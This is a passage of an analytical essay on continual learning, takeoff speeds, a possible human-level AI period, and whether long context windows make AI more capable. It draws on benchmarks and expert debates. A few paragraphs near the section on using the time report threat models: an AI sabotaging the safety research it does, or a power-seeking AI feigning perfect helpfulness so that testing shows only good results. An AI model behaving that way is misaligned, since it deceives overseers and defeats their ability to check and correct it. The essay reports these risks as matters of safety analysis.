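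A company could also retrain the model periodically on what its copies have done. Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the idea of specialised agents that bring what they learn at work back to a "hive mind" model. This could be done with on-policy self-distillation, which uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the record of a long session in its context, so it can draw on what worked. The student attempts the task without that record, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. The student learns the useful lessons without memorising the transcript, and nobody has to write an automatic test of whether the work was good.

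### What stands in the way

When a neural network learns tasks one after another, changes to its weights can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers reported this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a system for learning from deployment, cites evidence that language models also forget and that larger ones forget more. The brain seems to avoid this by dividing the work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

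IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common remedies for forgetting: mixing old data into new training, limiting changes to important weights, and adding capacity for new skills. It also covers Hope, a Google prototype in which parts of the network change at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that Hope's results were promising but did not solve the problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. He calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company. Sutton has a company to promote, but he also knows the subject as well as almost anyone.

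Even without forgetting, training needs a lot of data to change a model's behaviour. Patel illustrates this in his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, but its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, a 35-million-fold difference. A model can therefore learn a user's preferences from a single conversation in its context, but one conversation is too little data to train them into the weights. Some developers hope that very long contexts will make such training unnecessary.

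Cursor Tab, a commercial product that suggests edits to programmers, already uses a version of pooled learning. It uses data from more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggestions programmers accept, and it gets around the shortage of data by learning this one thing from all its users. Patel knows of no product that learns different things for different users in this way.

Businesses may not want a model that keeps changing, either. Goodhart told IBM that companies trust AI partly because its weights are fixed, so what worked yesterday should work today. Pooling makes that trust harder to keep, because a mistake that one copy learned could spread to all of them. A law firm would also be unlikely to let its copy share what it had learned from clients' files.

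### Whether pooled experience adds up to greater skill

A model that had merged a year's experience of every job might still be no better than an experienced worker at any of them. Experience in paediatrics, for example, doesn't make anyone much better at auditing. Combining the two would sometimes help, as in finding fraud in a hospital's accounts, but the model would still be a long way from superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

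To become better than people at one job, the model would need many copies doing that job, and each extra copy would probably add less than the one before. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal each, the next thousand to learn less, and the millionth perhaps to see nothing important that the others missed. He suggests that the improvement may follow a power law. If E is the error rate and N the number of copies, one such law would be:

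E(N) = E(1) · N^(−a)

The benefit of pooling then depends on a, for which Patel gives no value. If a is 0.5, a million copies working together make a thousandth as many errors as one copy. If a is 0.1, they make about a quarter as many. The value probably differs between jobs. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site accepted that copies doing consulting may stop encountering anything new, but argued that in research even the billionth copy could find something important that all the others had missed.

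Much of what people learn at work is also specific to one workplace. Patel describes a biologist whose recent work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, so training a model for each task would not be worthwhile. For the same reason, what a copy learns in one laboratory may be of little use in another.

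However, adapting to thousands of workplaces might make a model better at adapting to new ones. That general skill would make the pooled-learning argument much stronger. One of Patel's readers proposed testing this by checking whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training.

### Continual learning in 2026

AI agents on sale in 2026 do their continual learning mostly by keeping records. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, products such as Claude Cowork and Codex have built-in procedures to save memories and skills, and the agents have some choice over what to keep. Systems that update the weights from experience in deployment, such as CLaaS, are still mainly research projects.

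The exam tests how well agents build on earlier work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task consists of five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and agent software, all with fixed weights. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. The feedback and second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across the 17 combinations.

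These scores make the agents look weaker than they are, because an agent that fails one assignment also loses all the later ones in that task. Suppose an agent passes 75% of the assignments it reaches. It will complete all five in about 24% of tasks (0.75^5) and pass about 46% of all assignments, which is close to the best system's results. So that system was fairly good at each assignment it reached, but its totals show little sign that it improved from one assignment to the next. Later assignments may be harder, which could hide some learning.

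*Continual Learning Bench* tries to separate learning from existing ability by measuring how much an agent gains from experience. It covers six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks, and each set of tasks has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. Agents often drew overly broad conclusions from what they had just seen.

Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Patel was less optimistic. In a June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. With less than a month of 2026 left, the test results fit Patel's forecast better.

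Patel has since described how he thinks continual learning could work by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week in one session, and if the person approved of the result, the shared model would absorb what the AI had learned. Every user would then benefit from everyone else's sessions. The model could learn from millions of these weeks in parallel, but any lesson that depended on an earlier one would have to wait for the next round.

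## The case for a gradual human-level period

Almost everyone who expects a human-level period thinks that AI will eventually surpass the human level. They doubt that this will happen suddenly, or that the world will change immediately when it does. Their reasons are separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the others, and some of them conflict.

### No ceiling and no jumps

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe, assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the best people at a task. It also assumes that general capability won't jump as long as the inputs to AI development (computation, data and research effort) grow gradually. The plan is for systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That level is well above AGI as Genewein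 and colleagues define it and well below their superintelligence, so it falls inside the human-level period.

The first evidence against a ceiling is that machines are already far ahead of people at some tasks. In 2024 the best chess program was rated 3643. The highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Under the standard formula, a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the program should take 98.8% of the points against Carlsen at his best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, beats the most capable scientists at that task. Each of these programs does only one thing, but AI has been getting more general, so Shah and colleagues expect superhuman ability to spread to more tasks. Their newest examples of general systems date from 2024, and later models are much more capable.

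They also searched for a principled argument that AI would stop improving at the level of the best people, and found none. The failed search is only weak evidence that no such limit exists, but many superhuman programs also work quite differently from people, so there is no obvious reason for them to share people's limits. Shah and colleagues add that AI might not need to surpass individual people, because huge numbers of human-level systems running at high speed could produce results beyond anything people achieve.

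One argument against sudden jumps is that AI research is divided into many smaller problems, worked on by thousands of researchers with billions of dollars a year in funding. If progress requires solving all of these problems, then after a breakthrough on one, progress is still limited by the others. If one solution can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and a lucky year in one area tends to coincide with an ordinary year elsewhere.

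The history of technology roughly supports the case for gradual progress. Shah and colleagues cite a search by Grace and others for sudden advances in past technologies. It found several cases where some measure jumped by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. But Grace had looked hard for such cases, and concluded that the chance of one in AI was fairly low.

Results for language models support the same conclusion, provided that the tests are broad. One group of researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation that went into the model. Another group predicted scores on broad tests for models trained with ten times as much computation, and was off by up to 20 points. An error of 20 points could hide a fairly large jump, so calling these scores "predictable" is an overstatement.

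On single tasks, models sometimes do no better than chance at one size and well at the next. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a score jumped from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made this jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made it on a test that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Each time, training computation had risen by a factor of about ten or more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so developers who trained models at closer intervals might have seen the same rise spread over a year.

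Scoring can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Assuming errors are independent, a model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right about 0.6% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. Shah and colleagues admit that this is less comforting than it looks. People who use AI usually care about whole answers, and researchers may find a measure that shows the gradual progress only after the jump has surprised them.

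The plan can handle surprises that are fairly small, rare and confined to one skill. A model that suddenly gets much better at one thing will usually be held back by the things it still does badly. But if AI lacks just one important ability, as some people who expect a short human-level period believe, a jump in that ability would leave nothing to hold the model back.

Shah and colleagues think a new training method is unlikely to cause a large jump, though they don't rule it out. If a wholly different approach to AI replaced the current one, they would have to rethink the plan. Their evidence from language models comes from scaling up one approach, so it is a weak guide to how a new one would behave.

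### Why smooth progress can still be fast

The two assumptions are compatible because neither concerns the calendar. Let C be capability, x the inputs to AI development and t time. Then:

dC/dt = (dC/dx) · (dx/dt)

Continuity means dC/dx, the capability gained from a little more input, never becomes enormous. The absence of a ceiling at the human level means it doesn't fall to zero there. The remaining term, dx/dt, is how fast the inputs grow. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems doing research will make it very high.

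If each doubling of research effort makes AI one step better, and effort doubles once a year, AI improves by one step a year. If automated researchers allow effort to double every month, AI improves by twelve steps a year. A graph of capability against the number of doublings would show the same straight line in both cases.

So someone who accepts continuity should expect developers to build systems at the levels in between, but they can still expect the human-level period to last only weeks.

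### The slightly worse AI that comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a different argument for gradual change, based on how useful AI will be at each stage. He argued that it's easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any world-transforming AI first. That version would be nearly as useful and would bring nearly as much economic growth and military power. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, weaker systems should already have changed the world a great deal.

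Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At the ordinary growth rate of about 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If Christiano is right, people should see several years of growth at roughly six times the ordinary rate before growth becomes explosive.

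Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that a precursor nearly always exists but denied that it has to matter. The first self-sustaining nuclear reactor had a precursor that wasn't quite self-sustaining, but it came only an hour earlier. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, contained little new and still broke the trend in Go performance. Yudkowsky also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

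Christiano and Yudkowsky both discussed chimpanzees, whose brains are much like human ones but who have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano explained that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Traits that are not being selected for can change suddenly, but AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so usefulness should improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only how AI might differ from evolution, not that it will. He argued that a fairly small number of small genetic changes produced a creature that could build nuclear plants, so capability rose very steeply along at least one route to general intelligence.

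Christiano's point seems to apply better to commercial AI, where competition encourages early releases, than to a system that a laboratory builds and uses in private.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano later compared forecasts, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano initially gave less than 4%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least four, but it is a single event. Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy, so the result is only weak evidence against the prediction about world output.

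### More workers before better workers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, expects developers to reach "human-level-ish" AI and have some time to use it before anything far more capable exists. In 2023, he expected the change to be explosive by historical standards and acknowledged that Davidson's model implied a gap of perhaps only months. But he saw no reason to think it more likely than not that AI would outgrow its supervisors too quickly for them ever to work with safe human-level systems.

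A lot depends on how AI systems improve AI once they start. They could make it cheaper to run, so that a company could afford more copies, or they could make each system more capable. A company that has 100,000 human-level AI researchers and halves the cost of running each one can have 200,000 for the same money. Its managers can judge each piece of work about as well as before, though they have twice as much to check. If the company instead makes each researcher far better than any person, its managers may no longer understand the work they are checking. Karnofsky thought that growth in numbers would make it easier to keep AI doing what its developers intend, though still not easy.

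The distinction shows how a human-level period could last, but Karnofsky didn't think that was the more likely outcome. In 2023 he guessed that the growth would come more from the ability of each system, although he found it hard to say and allowed for a mixture.

Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence may consist of millions of copies of an AI, so the human-level period could also end without any single copy becoming smarter than a person. Enough human-level copies, if they coordinated well, could outperform tens of thousands of experts.

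Karnofsky also started from some of the same facts as the information-intake argument. In 2023 he listed additions that might turn the models of the day into AI that could transform the world, including greater scale, training on images and perhaps video as well as text, much better handling of very long contexts, and a way for a model to hand parts of a task to copies of itself. He imagined that a model could keep hundreds of pages in its context window while someone taught it a job by giving it a few examples, criticising its attempt and repeating the process, which is roughly how an office trains a new employee.

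In his account, long context and multimodal input help bring AI up to the human level, not far beyond it. If a model needs hundreds of pages of teaching to learn a job that a person would pick up from a short conversation, it is using its long context to make up for a weakness.

Karnofsky's account of the period had changed little by July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He again described a stage of human-level-ish AI that might last only a few months. He called the overall hope "success without dignity", meaning that humanity might come through despite handling AI badly.

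He seems to have become more optimistic. In 2023 he gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew. In the interview he gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people stayed reckless, though that isn't quite the same question. By then he had joined Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has a large financial stake in it.

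### Slow use outside the laboratory

Some people expect gradual change even if AI improves very quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They want people to work out how to make drug testing faster.

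Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Generative AI had a similar gap between access and use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are surely higher now.

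Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes are dangerous, and they think it should. They describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would hold even if research could speed up progress in AI methods arbitrarily. The argument therefore doesn't address how long a laboratory would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

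If a company builds AGI one year and superintelligence the next, the human-level period lasts one year by the definition used so far. But hospitals might take two years to adopt the AGI and ten to adopt the superintelligence. Their patients would then have human-level AI for nine years, while the company had something far more capable throughout. An AI laboratory has few of a hospital's reasons to wait, since most of its work happens on computers and it can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has seen it.

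In some fields, slow deployment could also delay the development of more capable AI. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing on real roads. An AI that had to learn surgery or negotiation from real cases would face similar delays on the way to superintelligence. Even so, a laboratory might have a system far better than people at mathematics and programming long before then.

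Slow adoption makes Christiano's prediction harder to believe. World output can't double in four years if businesses take decades to adopt the AI that would double it. Yudkowsky used this point against Christiano in 2021. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that designing one in an hour would gain almost nothing because bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expected this to continue until some AI was capable enough to get around the bureaucracy, so the economy would look normal until the world suddenly changed.

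Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, reject the view that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whether a sufficiently capable AI would have to wait for anyone's permission.

### What people could do with the time

Shah and colleagues want to use the period to test safety methods on real systems. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can discover which assumptions were wrong while the mistakes are still small. They can prepare for abilities the next few rounds of scaling might bring, and leave more distant ones until there is evidence about how those would arise.

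Karnofsky puts more weight on the work AI itself could do. He told 80,000 Hours that even a few months of human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work. The figure is plausible if companies can run enough copies. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and a computer can run for all 8,760, so a million copies working at human speed for three months would do about 1.1 million person-years.

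He suggested in 2023 that they might analyse the internal workings of more capable models, or act as watchdogs that argue why another AI is dangerous. Safety research might not have to keep pace with AI for long. A cheap method that kept working for more capable systems could be enough, as could a demonstration of danger that persuaded governments to act.

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slower transition is more likely to end well on the whole. But it isn't safer in every way. Very capable AI would cause large economic and social changes before superhuman AI appeared, so people would face the greatest danger in a world that was already hard to recognise.

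Yudkowsky doubted that people would make good use of a warning anyway. He pointed out that Covid came in fairly predictable waves and regulators still worked at a leisurely pace.

A few months may also be too short, no matter how many person-years of work AI can do in that time. A million researchers can run a million experiments at once, but they can't make a three-month experiment finish in a week. People would still have to understand the results and decide what to do about them, and governments would have to pass any new laws.

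The AI's help might also be untrustworthy. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, could sabotage the research it does. Karnofsky described a case that would be even harder to detect, in which an AI that wanted power might do best by being perfectly helpful and waiting, because people would put it in charge of more and more. Months of testing would then produce only good results.

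In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked how Google DeepMind's plan would work if progress became very fast. Albanie, a co-author who worked mainly on the plan's assumptions, said researchers would keep measuring how far ahead their current safety methods would work, and develop new ones before those stopped working. Filan asked what would happen if they needed new methods every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work. He said development would have to stop if nobody could be confident enough in the results.

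Someone would have to be willing to stop AI progress, but Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down. He also said that if everyone who shared his worries left the field, progress would slow only slightly.

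## Does taking in more information make a system more capable?

The information-intake argument rests on a comparison with people. The comparison is harder than it looks, because people already take in a great deal.

### What people take in

At Epoch AI's rate for recording a computer screen, 500 tokens a second, a million-token context window fills in about 33 minutes. At the same rate, everything a person sees in a 16-hour waking day would come to 28.8 million tokens, or about 29 context windows. A year would come to about 10.5 billion tokens.

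The rate is a guess about what a computer needs, and other guesses give smaller totals. At one frame a second and 70 tokens a frame, the lower of the figures Google lists, a day uses about 4 million tokens. Even that is four times what the leading commercial models can hold. Taking in hours of video is not in itself superhuman, since a toddler has usually taken in hours of visual input by midday.

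A machine's real advantages are speed, exact recall and the ability to be copied. For example, 29 copies could each watch a different half hour of the day's footage at the same time, though one would then have to combine the findings.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is known for comparing what a young child sees with the text that trains a language model. His comparison can be reconstructed from an estimate by Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, that the optic nerve from one eye can carry about 100 megabits a second or less. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours could have received up to 1.4 × 10^15 bytes through two eyes. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes a token, receives 6 × 10^13 bytes, so the child could have received up to about 24 times as much data.

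People use very little of what their senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour carries about ten. They base the second figure on examples. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects.

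The measure deliberately counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. For example, it counts which key someone presses, but not how hard they press it.

Counting this way reverses the comparison with the child. At ten bits a second, the four-year-old has taken in about 580 million bits. The model's training text, at one bit a character, holds about 60 trillion bits, or about 100,000 times as many.

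Neither count is a good measure of experience. The first includes every flicker on a wall that the child stared at for an hour, while the second includes only what a person could act on or remember, and may miss slow, unconscious learning. Zheng and Meister consider this objection but doubt that such learning adds much. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to the narrower range of angles, learned about two bits. That figure seems fair for the general statistics of a scene, but it is little help in estimating how much looking it takes to learn how milk pours or what a dog is about to do.

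The ten-bit figure gives the information-intake argument some support. People can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A machine that could follow every conversation would have a real advantage. But people have arranged most work so that someone who handles ten bits a second can do it. Zheng and Meister make this point about roads, which engineers designed for human drivers. A machine that takes in information a thousand times faster would gain little at a junction built for people, though it would gain much more if someone rebuilt the junction for machines.

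### Finding one fact and combining many

A model only has to locate one sentence to find one company's profit in a stack of annual reports. But to work out which company's profit fell the most, it has to find the right figures in every report, because any company it misses could be the answer. If its errors are independent, a model that finds each figure 99% of the time will find all of 100 figures only 37% of the time.

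*SCOUT* (2026), a paper on how AI systems read long texts, describes leading models as nearly perfect at finding a single planted sentence, the kind of test Google used for Gemini 1.5. But it says these scores create an illusion that the long-context problem is solved. On one harder test it cites, accuracy drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the text only implies the key information. On another, models fail to combine evidence scattered across a document.

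*CorpusQA* (2026) tests this kind of combining with questions that require analyzing a whole collection of documents. On collections of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 50.7. Only three of the models tested could accept that much text, and the other two did far worse, with MiniMax-M1 scoring 11.6.

A larger collection gives a model more to combine as well as more to read, so the drop could come from either. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) helps separate the two, because all of its synthetic tasks use 128,000 tokens of text. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The leading models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but all of their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. So models can fail on a hard enough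 question even when the text fills only an eighth of a modern context window. However, the researchers generally limited each model's output to 16,000 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a long document in writing.

Newer models are better at this. *CorpusQA* tested models from 2025, and the models in the other test are also a generation or more behind. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on a test of reasoning over up to a million tokens, which suggests that developers have fixed at least part of the problem. But scores on different tests aren't comparable, and the collapse on harder questions is a reason to wait for more than one good result.

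A low score also doesn't mean that a person would do better. A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so someone with only an afternoon would answer almost no questions about a collection that size correctly, while a team with several weeks might answer nearly all of them. A model that gets half the questions right in a few minutes is far more useful than the person with the afternoon. But the information-intake argument assumes that the model knows the material as well as people who have studied it, and a model with that score doesn't.

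People combine hundreds of facts by writing them down, sorting them and checking for gaps, and would do badly if they had to keep them all in their heads. AI systems can work in the same way. For collections of four and ten million tokens, which were too long for the models to take in at once, *CorpusQA* tested systems that search the documents or build up a memory as they read. Giving a model selected material can also work better than giving it everything. In the Kalamang experiments, a model translated better with 800 tokens of well-chosen examples than with an entire book.

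### Hour-long video

Video makes it easier to compare people and models directly, because a person can watch an hour-long recording in an hour and answer the same questions as a model.

In 2024, people were far better than the AI models tested at answering questions about long videos. *HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used 12,976 five-choice questions about 500 first-person videos, each between 20 minutes and two hours long. The questions covered summaries, tracking objects, the order and causes of events, and finding the way from one room to another. Human experts got 85.0% right, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 37.3%, and GPT-4 did only slightly better than the 20% expected from random guessing.

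Google DeepMind introduced another test that year, with questions about walking-tour films that last an hour or more. *Perception Test 2024* (2024) reports that ten people answered each question and got 99.6% right overall. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system in the following year's competition scored 78.0%, almost double the previous year's best.

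That competition had only 59 questions, so 78.0% means 46 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Chance could easily explain part of the improvement, but not the gap between 78% and 99.6%. The two prize-winning systems also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to caption short segments and then reasoned step by step toward an answer, rather than taking in the hour as a whole.

The newest test with a human baseline uses recordings of surgery. Surgeons put sponges, needles and other objects into a patient during an operation and have to get them all out again. Mayer, Luttner and colleagues (2026), in *HeiCo-FOCUS*, wrote 30,000 questions about such objects, based on 96 hours of video from 30 bowel operations. Some questions concern a single image, some a clip of up to five minutes, and some the whole operation up to a given moment, which can be nearly five hours in. Two surgical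 residents and a medical student answered 300 of them, and ten models answered the same 300. These were the results:

| What the question covers | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| A single image | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| A clip of up to 5 minutes | 69.8% | 57.7% |
| An operation from its start, 5 to 296 minutes | 57.4% | 50.5% |

People did better throughout, but the gap was smallest for the longest videos. Between clips and whole operations, people's scores fell by 12 points and the best model's by 7. People got 35% right on questions that required adding up events over time and 40% on questions about how long something lasted. So long videos strain human memory as well, and much of the models' trouble seems to come from recognising what the picture shows. But with only 300 questions across three categories, a gap of seven points could be partly due to chance.

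On the full set of questions about whole operations, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 56.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% without seeing any video, so about half of the best score could be reached without watching. Models did worst on questions about when things happened, averaging 26.9% for short clips and 12.6% for whole operations. Stronger models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, have come out since.

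Models have caught up with people on some tests that use shorter videos. *InternVideo3* (2026) reports that a small open model scored 76.6 on EgoSchema, which uses clips of a few minutes, compared with a reported human score of 76. On hour-long video, no published result shows a model matching people, though the gap has shrunk from 48 points in 2024 to 22 and then to 7. Each gap was measured on a different test, so the trend is only approximate.

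*PerceptionComp* (2026) suggests that people's advantage comes from being able to rewatch. Its questions require evidence from several moments in a video. People who could watch only once scored 19.0%, which is close to chance, while experts who could rewatch freely reached 100%. The strongest models tested, including versions of Gemini 3, scored in the mid-40s.

The models easily beat people who watched the video once but lost badly to people who could rewind it. This is odd if what matters is holding everything at once, because a model with the video in its context window never needs to rewind. People did well because they worked out what they needed to see and then looked for it. Models also improved when researchers gave them more frames or let them reason for longer.

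### What models miss between frames

The number of tokens a model needs for a video is:

T = D · f · k

Here D is the length of the video in seconds, f is the number of frames per second and k is the number of tokens per frame. If T can't exceed the context window, a longer video means fewer frames per second or less detail in each frame.

Mayer and colleagues gave the models 300 evenly spaced frames for each question about a whole operation. The longest operation lasted 296 minutes, so the models got one frame every 59 seconds. If a surgeon takes ten seconds to put in a sponge, the chance that any frame shows it is about 17%. Anything that goes in and comes out between two frames doesn't appear at all. Even a frame that shows the movement can't show whether the sponge was going in or coming out. To tell, a model needs at least two frames of the same movement, or it has to infer the direction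 from the frames a minute before and after.

The frames were also small enough that a thread or a needle tip could disappear. They were 210 by 360 pixels, and a high-definition picture has about 27 times as many pixels.

Cost was one reason for sampling so few frames. At Epoch AI's 250 tokens a frame, 300 frames take 75,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a million-token window. Filling the window would have allowed a frame every 4.4 seconds, while one frame a second for the entire operation would take 4.4 million tokens. The scores therefore understate what models could do with more frames, though in practice a model may receive just as little of a five-hour video.

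People also sample what they see. As Zheng and Meister point out, human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and the impression of a fully detailed scene is an illusion. But a surgeon looks at the sponge because it matters, whereas evenly spaced frames cover it no more closely than a minute of idle waiting. Software that searches a video and loads only the relevant parts, like the mode Google now offers, should help more than a larger context window.

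### Lawrence's argument that narrow communication produces abstraction

Better sampling and larger context windows wouldn't answer Neil Lawrence's objection that people learn to think in abstractions because they communicate so slowly. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, bases the argument on a ratio:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate

A desktop computer performs about 10^10 operations a second and can send about 10^9 bits a second, so its factor is about 10. Simulating a human brain might take 10^18 operations a second, and people communicate at roughly 100 bits a second, which gives a factor of 10^16. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside the figure. But the argument would still hold if the estimate were a million times too high, because the human factor would still be 10^10.

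In the lecture notes *R255*, Lawrence illustrates the idea with Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor who could move only one eyelid after a stroke. Bauby wrote a book by blinking, at about two minutes a word, so he had reason to think hard about each word and what readers would make of it. Lawrence argues that everyone is in a milder version of Bauby's position. People can communicate almost none of what goes on in their heads, so they have to judge what the listener can work out alone and say only the rest.

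*Living Together* gives an example that Lawrence heard from the screenwriter Beau Willimon. A man knows that his partner's mother has been seriously ill. He comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears, because she knows that he knows. The scene works without words only because each has a detailed model of the other, whereas two computers could copy the relevant data across.

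Lawrence suggests that machines can work without such models because they have so much data. With enough records of what people have done, software can predict what they will do next without modeling their reasons. He expects these predictions to fail in unfamiliar circumstances.

Strictly speaking, this argument is about communication between minds, since people's eyes take in plenty of information. But the same reasoning applies to a very large context window. A machine that can keep a whole book in its context doesn't have to decide what the book is about, unlike someone who can keep only a page of notes.

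Genewein and colleagues reply that models pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, from human writing, and one of Lawrence's examples now supports this. His lecture notes use the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" as something a computer can't understand in depth. Current chatbots easily explain the story, including why it is sad. They may not understand it as a parent would, but they have clearly learned more about people than how to predict the next advertisement someone will click.

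Models also face a bottleneck in training. If English contains one bit of information per character, a token contains about 4 bits. Llama 3 70B's weights can hold only 0.075 bits per training token, which is less than 2% of the information in the text. The model can't memorise most of its training text, so it has to find patterns that cover many cases. Lawrence's worry therefore applies less to training than to the context window, where every token stays available and nothing forces the model to summarise.

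However, inheriting abstractions may not be enough for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People took centuries to form those concepts by observing the world and testing their ideas against it. If models can only recombine existing human concepts, a single system might stay near the human level in this respect however much it reads, though large groups of such systems might still go well beyond it.

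Recombining existing concepts can still achieve a lot. The same paper mentions a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, both of which OpenAI's systems produced in 2026. Mathematicians could state those problems in terms they already had. The results show that a system can far exceed most people's abilities using inherited concepts, but they don't settle whether it could have invented those concepts.

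A larger context window alone wouldn't remove the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues think a system may have to form concepts from raw sensory data and then check them against reality. Tests that involve chemical reactions or living things can't run faster than those processes do. If they are right, progress beyond the human level could depend more on how fast a system can run experiments than on how fast it can read.

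### Contexts of ten million tokens and more

For most jobs, the important comparison is between the system and an experienced employee, who knows things nobody has written down. Epoch AI thinks a model with a very long context could gain similar knowledge through in-context learning from the record of its own work.

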